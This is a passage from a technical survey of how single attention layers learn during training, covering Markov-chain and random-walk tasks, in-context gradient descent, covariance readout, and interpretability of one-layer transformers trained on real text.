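Huang's result shows that training the output weights first can work, but not that this order is necessary or that the two sets of weights would follow it if they trained together. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* examines both points, mostly on recognition tasks instead of next-token prediction. In the main task, the model reads a string of any length and decides whether it contains a particular symbol, which the model has to identify from labelled examples. The model has one attention score and one output weight per symbol. The solution is to put all the attention on the target symbol whenever it occurs, and to give a large output weight to that symbol alone.

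With 50 symbols and both sets of weights training together, the target gained a lead over the other symbols first in output weight and then in attention. Its attention lead reached 0.1 only at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127.

The paper then proves that the order matters. Suppose attention starts out uniform and takes one gradient step before the output weights are trained. However long the output weights then train, the error stays above a fixed constant for at least one choice of target, because the output weights had no information about the target when attention was updated. If the output weights take one step first, then attention takes one step, and then the output weights train to convergence, the error can be made as small as desired for every target.

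For 50 symbols, an error of 0.01 and an output step size of 24, the theorem requires a step size above 21,000 for that single attention step. The step must be this large because one output step separates the target from the other symbols only slightly, so the signal that reaches attention is very weak.

The table gives test accuracies from random starting weights on three of the paper's six tasks. In the second task, the model must predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the third, it must detect whether a string contains both of two target symbols.

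| Training plan | One symbol | Token after an earlier match | Two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Output weights only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output weights | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Output weights, attention, output weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| All together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two-symbol task is an exception, since training attention alone works about as well as the three-phase plan. The model for this task has four attention heads, each with its own random output weights. The paper's likely explanation is that some heads happen to favour a target symbol, so their attention gets a useful signal from the start. The lag may therefore be weaker in real transformers, which have many heads. On another task, attention lagged only briefly and then grew as fast as the output weights.

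Tian and colleagues assume that the output weights learn faster. The paper suggests that this assumption may reflect the order in which the layer has to learn. The results for one head support this, but the proofs cover only the one-symbol task.

### The focus-dilution cycle

The analyses so far keep the token embeddings fixed. *Focus and Dilution* trains the embeddings, the query and key matrices and an output projection together, all at the same learning rate. Attention then lags because of the starting weights, which are random numbers of a small size ε.

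The data come from a Markov chain. With probability λ, the next token repeats the current one. Otherwise, it is a random draw from fixed frequencies π:

P(j follows i) = λ + (1 − λ)π_j if i = j, and (1 − λ)π_j otherwise

In most of the analysis, one token is frequent and all the others are equally rare. If λ = 0.5 and the frequent token has π₁ = 0.75, it follows itself with probability 0.875 and follows any other token with probability 0.375. Contexts are very long, and the model has no positional encoding, feed-forward layer or residual connection.

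**Condensation.** When all the weights have size ε, the embeddings and the output projection change at a rate of order ε, while the query and key matrices change at a rate of order ε⁵. The gradient for the attention scores is multiplied by the product of the embeddings and the output projection, which has size ε². The gradient for the query matrix is also multiplied by the embeddings twice and the key matrix once, which adds a factor of ε³. For ε = 0.01, the two rates are of order 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰. If the weights are exactly zero, the gradient for the attention scores is zero, as in the example with g = 0.

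Meanwhile, the gradient for the product of the embeddings and the output projection is, up to sign,

π (π − 1/d)ᵀ

where d is the vocabulary size and 1/d stands for a vector with that value in every entry. This matrix has rank one, so it pushes all the embeddings in one direction. Their lengths become proportional to the token frequencies, and the output projection learns to favour tokens that are more frequent than average. Training then approaches a critical point, a place where the gradient is zero. The model there predicts the frequencies π after every token, which is unigram prediction.

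*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) had already reported this separation in binary classification, for a transformer with a feed-forward layer. The value and output matrices first condense onto one direction while the query and key matrices hardly change. Once the outer weights have settled, the query and key matrices start to train and approach low rank.

**Focus.** The critical point is a saddle, which means that it is stable in some directions and unstable in others. Only the attention weights have an unstable direction. If α is the shared direction of the embeddings, then close to this point

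dW_Q/dt = c α αᵀ W_K

dW_K/dt = c α αᵀ W_Q

with a positive constant c. The parts of the two matrices along α reinforce each other and grow as e^(ct). The constant is proportional to λ, so if tokens never depended on their predecessors, attention would not grow.

The attention score between query i and context token j becomes proportional to π_i π_j, the product of their frequencies, so the most frequent token gets the highest score for every query. In the paper's synthetic experiment, four tokens have frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. If the scores are 10π_i π_j, the most frequent token gets 99.6% of the attention when the query is that same token, 90% when the query is the second most frequent token, and 76% when it is the rarest. Under uniform attention, it would get 75% in each case.

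The frequent token is more likely to follow itself than to follow any other token, so the model lowers its loss by predicting it more strongly when it is the query. Because all the embeddings lie on one line, attention can make only this kind of distinction between queries.

**Dilution.** As attention grows, it starts to change the embeddings. The paper proves that a weighted difference between the frequent token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings grows exponentially. In the experiments, the rare tokens' embeddings shrink. An attention score is proportional to the lengths of both embeddings, so when a rare token is the query, its scores shrink too and its attention spreads out again. The frequent token keeps attending to itself.

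**A new direction.** At this stage the model can distinguish the frequent token from the rare ones, but not the rare ones from each other. If the rare tokens are equally frequent, training can reach another critical point, where no force pushes the embeddings off their shared line. A small difference δ between the rare tokens' frequencies is enough to create such a force. For a vocabulary of three tokens, the paper shows that, under a mild condition, an instability of order δ pushes the embeddings off the line, while any instability along the line is at most of order δ². The embeddings then gain a second direction, and a new cycle can begin among the remaining tokens.

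The four-token experiment followed this sequence. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token rose together for all the queries. Afterwards, that token attended to itself and the others attended to it less. Later, while the model was learning the second token, the embeddings of the third and fourth shrank and regrew in the same way. The theory describes one cycle in detail. The paper's hypothesis is that each later cycle repeats the first on a smaller set of tokens, and this experiment supports it.

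The paper also reports training the same model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. In one WikiText context, attention from the word "continue" first spread out, then focused on the whitespace token, spread out again and settled on "continue" itself. Attention from the word "been" in a TinyStories context changed similarly. The embedding of the whitespace token kept growing, while those of other tokens shrank for a time. On real text, the embeddings of even the most frequent tokens occasionally shrank, which the paper attributes to variation between training batches.

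By the end of these runs, many tokens attended mainly to themselves, which the paper interprets as bigram prediction. The lack of a residual connection probably contributes to this, because without one the last token's embedding can reach the output only through attention.

### Does attention leave frequent tokens or rush to them?

In Tian and colleagues' account, attention to tokens such as "the" decreases because they occur with many next tokens. *Focus and Dilution*, whose set-up differs in several ways, describes attention to such tokens increasing rapidly because they are frequent.

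| | Tian and colleagues | *Focus and Dilution* |
|---|---|---|
| What a long context reveals about the next token | Distinct tokens identify it | Nothing beyond the last token |
| Weights that train | Two free tables, starting at zero | Embeddings and matrices, starting small |
| Relative speed | Output weights faster by assumption | Equal learning rates, but attention starts late |
| Attention to the query token | Not allowed | Allowed, and useful |
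| First movement of attention | Away from common tokens | Towards the most frequent token |

The conflict comes mostly from the papers' different assumptions about the data. In a long Markov context, each token's share of the context is the same whatever token comes next. All tokens are then common in Tian and colleagues' sense, and there are no distinct tokens for attention to move to. If we put identical classes into their growth equation, s is 1 and f_nl equals f_n′l, so every term is zero and no score changes. No data set satisfies the assumptions of both papers, because Tian and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case and the theory in *Focus and Dilution* doesn't cover contexts that contain informative words.

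Small starting weights force all the embeddings onto one line, so attention can rank tokens only by the length of their embeddings. A free table of scores has no such limit and can treat "bark" and "house" differently from the first step.

But small starting weights don't always favour frequent tokens. When the context is informative, they can pick out distinctive tokens too. In Chen and Luo's classification task, the weights condense onto a sum of all the training tokens, in which tokens from examples with one label are added and tokens from examples with the other are subtracted. Even a common token cancels out if it is equally frequent under both labels.

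The same calculation works for next-token prediction. Suppose a context token has the same share of the context before every possible next token. Its row in the first gradient is that share times the difference between the next-token frequencies and a uniform distribution. If all next tokens are equally frequent, the row is zero. Otherwise, the context token helps the model learn the overall next-token frequencies, and it helps more if it is more common. Word frequencies in real text vary widely, so one would expect a layer with small starting weights to attend to frequent tokens first and to distinctive ones later.

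The WikiText example fits the first half of this prediction, since attention moved to the whitespace token and later away from it. It doesn't test the second half, because attention settled on the query token and not on an informative word elsewhere in the context. A residual connection would give the output weights direct access to the query token, so the layer would not need to attend to it for that information. Tian and colleagues expect that with a residual connection, context tokens would compete only within the group of next tokens that share a query. "House" would then lose attention after "the" because it doesn't help predict whether "dog" or "cat" comes next, even if it helps distinguish both from words that follow other queries.

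The relative learning speeds affect when attention starts and stops changing more than which tokens it prefers. The faster the output weights learn, the earlier the attention mixture stops changing. The late start in *Focus and Dilution* depends on the size of the starting weights, since the gap between ε and ε⁵ closes as ε approaches 1. For real text, the evidence that attention turns first to frequent tokens comes from a few tracked tokens in a one-layer, one-head model.

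## When does the layer learn to average, or to look at a position?

Most of the theorems so far concern layers that receive no positional information, so they can select tokens only by their identity. For some data, a layer does better by ignoring the context, attending to a fixed position regardless of the token there, or averaging over the whole context. Which of these it learns depends on the source of the data, the other parts of the layer, and the initial weights.

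### A chain that needs no attention

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, train a one-layer transformer on a Markov chain with two tokens, 0 and 1. After a 0, the next token is 1 with probability p. After a 1, it is 0 with probability q. If p + q is below 1, a 1 is more likely after a 1 than after a 0. If p + q is above 1, a 1 is more likely after a 0. In the long run, the fraction of 1s is p/(p + q).

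The best possible prediction is bigram prediction, which uses only the last token. Makkuva and colleagues prove that in a layer with a residual connection and a feed-forward layer, some setting of the weights gives this solution for all p and q strictly between 0 and 1. Training found it in runs with p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and sequences of 1,024 tokens. Averaged over five runs, the part of the vector that came from attention was then only about 1% as long as the whole vector. The layer had in effect switched attention off and relied on the residual connection, so a map of its attention weights would be almost no help in explaining how it predicts.

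With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the same layer learned only unigram prediction. It gave token 1 a probability of about 0.38 after every token, although the correct values are 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The loss settled at this chain's unigram level of 0.67, above the bigram level of 0.62.

### Why tied weights cause trouble

The difference comes from weight tying, a common practice in which the prediction head reuses the embedding vectors. Makkuva and colleagues prove that, with tied weights and p + q above 1, the loss has a local minimum where the embedding is zero. At this point the layer ignores its input, and a constant added to the logit sets the prediction. The trained layer was close to this point. Its head had a length of about 0.01, so the input could change the logit by only about 0.04. Without tying, the same point is a saddle, and training reached the bigram solution.

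A smaller model explains why. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, observed that the trained weight matrices all have approximately rank one and share a single direction, and that a layer which starts in this form roughly keeps it. They therefore describe the layer with two numbers, the embedding size e and a feed-forward weight w, and at first leave attention out. Let D be the logit of token 1 after a 1 minus its logit after a 0. Then

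D = e²(1 + 2w|w|)

and the bigram solution requires

D = log[(1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq)]

The required value of D is 2.23 for p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, but −1.39 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. When w is 0, D equals e² and can't be negative. The head compares the last token's embedding with itself, so the layer can only make that token more likely to repeat. For an alternating chain, the feed-forward layer has to reverse the sign, which requires w to be below −1/√2 (about −0.71). Untying the weights replaces e² with a product of two separate numbers, which can be negative even when w is 0.

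### The role of the starting weights

When e is small, gradient flow on this model gives

de/dt = 2π₀π₁(1 − p − q)(1 + 2w|w|) e

where π₀ and π₁ are the long-run shares of the two tokens. If w also starts near zero, the bracket containing it is close to 1, and the sign of 1 − p − q decides what happens. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, e grows as e^(0.24t). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, it shrinks as e^(−0.14t), and the layer settles at the unigram solution. The feed-forward weight can't come to the rescue, because it changes at a rate proportional to |w|e². It slows down as e shrinks, and it can never cross zero.

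Makkuva and colleagues work out where training ends up from every starting point. The table omits starting points where e is exactly 0 or that lie on the boundary between regions. The threshold for e is √(w² − ln(−w) − 0.85).

| Starting weights | p + q below 1 | p + q above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w zero or positive | Bigram | Unigram |
| w between −0.71 and 0, e below the threshold | Bigram | Unigram |
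| w below −0.71, e below the threshold | Unigram | Bigram |
| w negative, e above the threshold | Bigram | Bigram |

Bad local minima therefore exist for both kinds of chain, but training from small random weights leads to them only when p + q is above 1. The last row describes starting weights that work even if p and q are unknown. These are far from the usual small random weights, since the threshold is 1.75 for w = −0.02 and 0.39 for w = −1.

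The prediction held in the full one-layer transformer, including attention. On the chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 ended at the unigram loss. Training from embedding entries of 0.5 and feed-forward matrices filled with 1 and −1 reached the bigram loss.

The full classification applies only to the two-number model, and it assumes that the constant in the logit always has its best value. With a third number for a simplified form of attention, Makkuva and colleagues prove that gradient flow still reaches a critical point, but they don't show which starting points lead to which solution. Depth also helps models reach the bigram loss. In the experiments of *Attention with Markov*, transformers with two or more layers stayed at the unigram loss for a while and then dropped to the bigram loss. The one-layer model in *Focus and Dilution*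 has a similar plateau.

### When the last token is the wrong one

A residual connection carries only the last token. Makkuva and colleagues therefore also tried a chain in which the next token depends on the second-to-last token instead of the last one, so the layer needs attention to retrieve that earlier token.

When the model could attend to the whole context, training failed. The model learned only unigram prediction, even with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, with or without tied weights, at every depth tried and after a search over training settings. Training succeeded only when attention was restricted to a window of recent tokens. A single layer learned the correct probabilities with windows of up to about 50 tokens, but learned only unigram prediction with a window of 100. Adding layers reduced the largest window that worked.

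Dilution is a likely reason. If attention starts out nearly uniform over W tokens, the covariance between their average and the next token is about 1/W times the variance of a single token, compared with 1/2 for the informative token alone. At W = 100, averaging therefore makes the signal about fifty times weaker. Chains whose transition probabilities change from sequence to sequence pose a different problem, because the layer must infer those probabilities from the context.

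### Selecting the last token by its position

*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* studies a layer that has to find the last token through attention. A walker moves around a circle of K places, one step clockwise with probability p and otherwise one step counterclockwise. The layer reads the places visited so far and predicts the next one. It has no residual connection, and its query is an empty token that carries only a position vector. The position vectors are mutually perpendicular, so the layer can score each position separately. The query-key matrix and the value matrix both start training at zero.

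*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* proves that the layer reaches the best possible accuracy if p is strictly between 0 and 1, there are more than four places, and the sequence is long enough. That accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the number of training steps needed to reach it doesn't grow with the sequence length. Attention then puts nearly all its weight on the last place visited, and the remaining weight shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer. The value matrix converges in direction to the table of transition probabilities, with an error of order 1/√T after T training steps.

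This layer and the two-token layer of Makkuva and colleagues both learn to predict from the last token, but attention supplies about 1% of the vector in one and nearly all of it in the other. The residual connection causes this difference. An attention pattern therefore depends on how information can reach the output as well as on the structure of the data.

The output weights again learn before attention does. In the first step, attention is uniform, so the value matrix learns from the average of all the places visited. Because the walker was recently close to where it will be next, this average differs slightly for each next place, which is enough to make the correct transitions the largest entries in the value matrix. From the second step on, those entries cause training to shift attention toward the last token, and the sharper attention gives the value matrix a cleaner signal.

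### When the average carries no information

At p = 1 the walker always moves clockwise, so the next place is certain. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* proves that the layer still never learns this task from zero starting weights if the context consists of complete laps. Every place then occurs equally often, so the average over the context is the same whatever comes next. All the entries of the value matrix stay equal, attention stays uniform, and accuracy stays at 1/K for every loss function and learning rate. An experiment with six places and contexts of 96 tokens, or 16 laps, gave an accuracy of about 17%.

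The proof depends on exact symmetry. With one more token in the context, the current place would occur 17 times and every other place 16 times, which would give training a weak signal. Random starting weights also break the symmetry, but learning remains slow. When these weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the layer came close to the best accuracy for p = 0.5 after around 400 steps, but for p = 1 it had not reached 100% after 1,000 steps.

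Two small question-answering tasks show the same contrast in natural language. In one, the question lists five fruits, each "apple" or "orange", and asks which occurs more often. The layer came close to 100% accuracy within 100 steps. In the other, the question states either "I prefer an apple to an orange" or "I prefer an orange to an apple", and asks which fruit the speaker prefers. Accuracy was still around 50% after 100 steps.

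Counting fruits requires only the average, so uniform attention is already a good solution. The two preference questions contain exactly the same words and have the same average, so if a layer starts with uniform attention, its output weights don't help it learn that order matters.

### Averaging as a step of gradient descent

In other data, nearly every part of the context is useful. Consider sequences of vectors in which a matrix M turns each vector into the next:

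x_{t+1} = M x_t

M stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences, so a fixed value matrix can't store it. The layer has to estimate M from the context, where each pair of neighbouring vectors provides evidence about it.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that next-token training teaches transformers to do this by gradient descent inside a single forward pass, without changing their weights. Such a learned optimisation procedure is called "mesa-optimization". The proposal builds on *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), which showed how to set the weights of one linear attention layer so that it performs a gradient step on input-output pairs. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so its attention weights are the scores themselves, which can be negative and needn't sum to 1.

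To see how this works, let A be an estimate of M, and measure its error on the context by

L(A) = ½ Σ_{i=2}^{t} ‖x_i − A x_{i−1}‖²

The gradient at A = 0 is −Σ x_i x_{i−1}ᵀ. One step of size η from zero therefore gives

A = η Σ_{i=2}^{t} x_i x_{i−1}ᵀ

and the prediction for the next vector is

A x_t = η Σ_{i=2}^{t} (x_{i−1} · x_t) x_i

The last line is linear attention. The query is the current vector x_t, the keys are the earlier vectors x_{i−1}, and the value for each key is the vector that followed it, x_i. The layer compares x_t with each earlier vector and adds up the vectors that followed, weighted by similarity.

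Suppose M rotates the plane by a quarter turn and the context is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1). The dot products of the last vector with the first three are 0, −1 and 0, so the layer outputs −1 times the vector that followed (0, 1), which is −1 × (−1, 0) = (1, 0). This is the correct next vector, but computing it this way requires a negative weight, which softmax attention can't produce.

The construction requires each token to contain a vector and its predecessor, so that the layer can match on one and return the other. *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) shows that an earlier softmax attention layer with two heads can build such tokens to any desired precision. The single layer therefore depends on input that another layer would have to prepare. The paper also finds that in linear attention without paired tokens, the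 heads are orthogonal to one another and the trained positional encoding captures trigonometric relations in the data.

### Which data lead to the gradient step?

Sander and colleagues find the weights that minimise the loss when every sequence starts with a vector of ones and M is diagonal, with possibly complex entries of absolute value 1. Each coordinate then rotates at its own speed without changing in size. They also restrict the relevant blocks of the weight matrices to multiples of the identity. The best such layer takes exactly one gradient step from zero, with a step size close to 3/(2T_max) when T_max, the longest context, is large.

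*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient flow converges to the gradient step. The proof requires the blocks to be multiples of the identity only at the start, and gives a condition on the first vector x₁ that keeps them so during training. A product of powers of up to four different coordinates of x₁ must have mean zero whenever one of the coordinates appears only to the first power. Certain fourth and sixth moments must also be finite. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments meet this condition, so a Gaussian x₁ qualifies, but a vector of ones does not. For a vector of ones, the paper proves convergence to the gradient step only if the weights keep a special structure. Without that structure, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

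A single gradient step isn't always a good estimator. For diagonal M, the sum over t − 1 pairs works out to

prediction for coordinate j = η(t − 1) x_{1j}² × (correct value) + interference

where x_{1j} is coordinate j of the first vector. The interference comes from the other coordinates and becomes relatively small in long contexts. The factor in front of the correct value should be 1, but no single η achieves this in general.

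In Sander and colleagues' setting, x_{1j} is 1 and the factor grows with the length of the context. With their step size, this factor is about 1.5t/T_max, so the prediction has the right size at two thirds of the maximum length and is 50% too large at the full length. Averaged over all lengths, the squared error tends to a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

Zheng and colleagues divide the sum by t − 1, which removes the dependence on length. But with a Gaussian start, x_{1j}² still differs from one coordinate to the next. For standard normal coordinates and very long contexts, the scale that minimises the loss is E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] = 3/15 = 1/5. The layer then predicts only a fifth of the correct value for a coordinate that started at 1, and 40% of the squared error remains however much context it reads. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' result that the trained layer can't recover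 the sequence from a standard normal start. If each coordinate started at 1 or −1 at random, x_{1j}² would be the same for all of them, and this error would disappear in long contexts.

### Softmax attention in very long contexts

Removing the softmax makes the gradient step exact, but for some data softmax attention performs nearly the same computation. In the simplified layer, a context token x gets an attention score of v · x, where v = W x_last. As the context grows, the weighted average approaches

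E[x e^(v·x)] / E[e^(v·x)]

where E denotes the average over the distribution of the context tokens. Suppose this distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix C. The standard formula for a Gaussian is

E[e^(v·x)] = exp(v·μ + ½ vᵀCv)

Differentiating both sides with respect to v gives

E[x e^(v·x)] = (μ + Cv) E[e^(v·x)]

so the output of the layer tends to

μ + Cv = μ + C W x_last

Exponential weighting thus shifts the average by the covariance times v. If two independent coordinates have mean zero and variances 4 and 1, and v is (0.5, 0.5), the output is (2, 0.5). The output depends on the tokens only through their mean and covariance.

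Xu and Fang call this a covariance readout. They prove a version for elliptical distributions, which are stretched or rotated forms of distributions that look the same in every direction. When the mean is zero, the output points in the direction C W x_last, though its length may differ from the Gaussian case.

The link to gradient descent appears when each token contains an input u and a target y. If the query and keys use only the inputs and the values use only the targets, the layer's output in the Gaussian case is proportional to Cov(y, u) u_last. The covariance is the long-run average of the products y_i u_iᵀ, so this is again one gradient step from zero. Xu and Fang checked this result with 16-dimensional inputs and found a close match after a few hundred examples. But they set the weights by hand instead of training them, so the experiment doesn't show that next-token training would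 find these weights.

### What the covariance result assumes

The limit requires a stationary and ergodic source, meaning that its statistics don't change over time and averages over one long sequence converge to the population values. Xu and Fang also prove that the mean squared distance from the limit is at most a constant times the total variance of the tokens divided by the context length n. This bound requires that dependence between distant tokens fade quickly enough, that the tails of the distribution be about as light as a Gaussian's, and that the attention scores have a standard deviation of at most 1.

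The bound on the scores rules out most hard retrieval. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the weighted average over a long context of n tokens is about as precise as an average of n/e^(s²) equally weighted tokens. This effective number is n/2.7 at s = 1. At s = 5 it is n divided by 72 billion, and no practical context is long enough for the approximation to hold.

The formula also depends on the distribution's elliptical shape, which a finite vocabulary doesn't have. Suppose one rare token makes up 1% of the context and has a one-dimensional embedding of 1, while all the other tokens have 0. With v = 10, the scores have a standard deviation just under 1, so the bound holds. The Gaussian formula, μ + Cv, gives an output of 0.11, but the real output is 0.996 because the rare token gets 99.6% of the attention. With v = 0.1, both give 0.011. For small scores, the formula is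 a good approximation for any distribution with light enough tails, so the covariance readout mainly describes soft averaging.

### Does generation become a first-order Markov chain?

If each attention layer adds only a fixed function of the current token, so does a stack of them. Xu and Fang prove that the mean squared distance between the final vector of a many-layer transformer and a function of the current token alone shrinks as 1/t for a text of length t. In the limit, generation is therefore a first-order Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. This holds however many layers there are, though extra layers can make the transition rule more complicated. Xu and Fang explain repetition by transition rules that lead back to the same few tokens.

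The theorem assumes that the vectors at every layer satisfy the conditions of the previous section, and it doesn't derive this from how the model generates text. Even the simplified layer can violate ergodicity when it generates from its own output. For example, in the context-conditioned Markov chain with two equally favoured tokens, each token's share settles at a level that differs from run to run. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary, especially across the turns of a conversation.

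Their attention scores also don't depend on position. The second-order chain of Makkuva and colleagues requires a head that always attends to the token two places back. The output of such a head depends on that token however long the text becomes, so a model that uses one needn't approach a first-order chain.

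## What does a layer trained on real text contain?

Most of the layers discussed so far were trained on synthetic data or had some parts fixed in advance. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) instead trains complete layers on ordinary text and works out their behaviour from the trained weights. Its models are one-layer transformers with a residual connection and several attention heads but no feed-forward layer, and the analysis leaves out biases and normalisation.

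### Two tables for each head

The residual connection adds the query token's embedding to the outputs of the heads. Because the prediction head is linear, the logits are then a sum of separate contributions:

logits = W_U W_E x_last + Σ_h Σ_t α_t^h (W_U W_OV^h W_E) x_t

Here x_t is a vector with a 1 in the entry for context token t and 0 everywhere else. W_E turns it into an embedding, W_U is the prediction head, and α_t^h is the attention weight that head h gives to token t. W_OV^h combines head h's value matrix with a projection back to the size of an embedding.

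The first term depends only on the last token, so it can only help with bigram prediction. It doesn't have to match the bigram frequencies exactly, because the heads also predict part of them. Elhage and colleagues find that it often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Each head contributes two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for each pair of query token and context token. The output-value table, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much a context token would change the logit of each possible next token if the head attended only to that context token. Li and colleagues' simplified layer has no bigram path and only one head, with a trainable query-key table and a fixed output-value table that only copies.

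With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but they can't vary independently. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) notes that the rank of each table is at most the size of the head. For a head of size 64, about 6.4 million numbers determine the table.

### Skip-trigrams and copying

Together, the two tables describe skip-trigrams, which consist of a context token, the query token and the next token, with any distance between the first two. One of Elhage and colleagues' examples is "Israel … K → nes", which helps the model complete "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Suppose a head gives "Israel" an attention weight of 0.5 when the query token is "K", and the output-value entry from "Israel" to "nes" is 6. The head then adds 3 to the logit of "nes", which makes it about 20 times as likely relative to any token whose logit the head does not change.

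Many of the largest entries concern copying, in which a context token raises its own logit. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* describes one of the 2021 examples, where the context token is "perfect". The query tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" attend to it strongly, and it raises the logit of "perfect" most, with smaller increases for "super", "absolute" and "pure". Another pattern completes words that the tokeniser has split. "Ralph" is one token when it follows a space, but is otherwise split into "R" and "alph". When the query token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

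The query tokens in the "perfect" example are all words that "perfect" can follow. Elhage and colleagues report that, in general, heads tend to attend to tokens that could plausibly come next and then copy them. This resembles the bigram filter expected from Li and colleagues' theorem on ordinary text, although here the values and the prediction head were also trained.

Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads using the eigenvalues of each output-value table. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that a group of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads of one model, the eigenvalues were largely positive.

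Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, in a table for two tokens, the first might raise its own logit by 4 and lower the second's by 2, while the second raises the first's by 3 and lowers its own by 1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet the second token makes itself less likely. Elhage and colleagues also looked at each token's effect on its own logit, and these effects tended strongly to be positive too. So most heads in this model had learned something close to the copying that Li and colleagues build in.

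A few heads in the one-layer models attend to tokens mainly based on their position. One attends to either the current token or the previous one, regardless of what those tokens are.

### Why the tables produce errors

A head's two tables can't represent every set of three-token patterns. The query-key table relates the context token to the query token, and the output-value table relates the context token to the next token, but neither relates all three. If a head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

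Suppose "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and "keep" has output-value entries of 4 for both "mind" and "bay". After either preposition, the head adds 2 to the logits of both nouns. The head can therefore promote words that complete phrases with "keep", but it can't favor "mind" after "in" or "bay" after "at".

The bigram path can limit the effect of this error. If "mind" follows "in" once in 1,000 times and "bay" once in 100,000, adding 2 to both logits multiplies each probability by at most 7.4, so "bay" stays below 1 in 10,000. The error is more harmful when the wrong combination is a common pair of words. A second head can remove the error if one head attends from "in" and raises only "mind", while the other attends from "at" and raises only "bay". However, a dozen heads have to handle a very large number of phrases.

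Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors but did not measure how much they add to the loss. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a different remedy, a form of attention that models three or more tokens jointly instead of two.

### When skip-trigrams compete

A list of skip-trigrams still doesn't fully describe the layer. The attention weights of a head sum to 1, so a context token can change the prediction just by drawing attention away from another token.

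A sum of skip-trigrams cannot predict the next token correctly in all four contexts if T follows "A C Q" and "B D Q" while F follows "A D Q" and "B C Q". In such a sum, A, B, C and D would each add a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. The two contexts followed by T require these four amounts to have a positive total, but the two followed by F require the same total to be negative.

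One layer with two heads can solve the task. When B is present, the first head gives it nearly all the attention, and because B's output-value entries are zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output. When B is absent, the head attends to C, which raises T, or to D, which raises F. The second head works the same way, except that A replaces B, C raises F, and D raises T. If we looked only at the output-value table, A and B would seem to do nothing, although each of them switches off a head.

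Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. The model's first attention layer receives token embeddings, so it is the closest match to a layer on its own. For each head, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the head's output vector as a sum of a few recurring components called features. They then searched the weights for pairs of context token and query token that activate each feature.

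A single pair, "If … then", explained most of the behaviour of one first-layer feature. Another feature responded to "://" followed later by "com", which usually marks the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurred, it drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. They confirmed the effect by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated a feature. The average activation fell further with each copy.

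Friedman and colleagues report absence rules in over a quarter of first-layer features in their abstract, but in over a third in their introduction. The distracting word is less common, occurring in 5 to 25% of the texts that contain the main pattern. Skip-trigrams therefore describe many ordinary cases well, but the tables don't show what happens in the rest. Friedman and colleagues also found a first-layer feature that grew stronger the more often "games" occurred, so the number of copies matters too.

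### Heads that average

Some first-layer heads in GPT-2 small are hardly selective in what they attend to. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) splits each attention score into a positional part and a token part. If all the tokens were identical, some heads would concentrate on nearby positions, some would spread their attention almost evenly, and some would have attention that declines slowly with distance.

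In six of the slowly declining heads, the token has only a weak effect on the score. The softmax denominator therefore sums many terms of similar size, so it stays nearly constant within one kind of text. Gibson treats it as a constant. Under that approximation, each context token adds a fixed contribution, weighted by its position, and the six heads together compute a weighted sum over the surrounding text, which is soft averaging.

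The feed-forward layer uses this average. Gibson measured the denominators on one sample text and read everything else from the weights. This was enough to identify hundreds of units in the first feed-forward layer that respond to the general character of a text. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "centre" push it one way, and "favor", "color" and "center" push it the other. The approximation is weaker for unusual texts. For example, some of the six heads put more weight on very common words like "the", which are rare in computer code, so their denominators on code are far from typical.

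The models that Elhage and colleagues studied have no feed-forward layer, which may partly explain why copying is so prominent in them. An average that reveals a text's style is more useful if a later component can combine it with other information.

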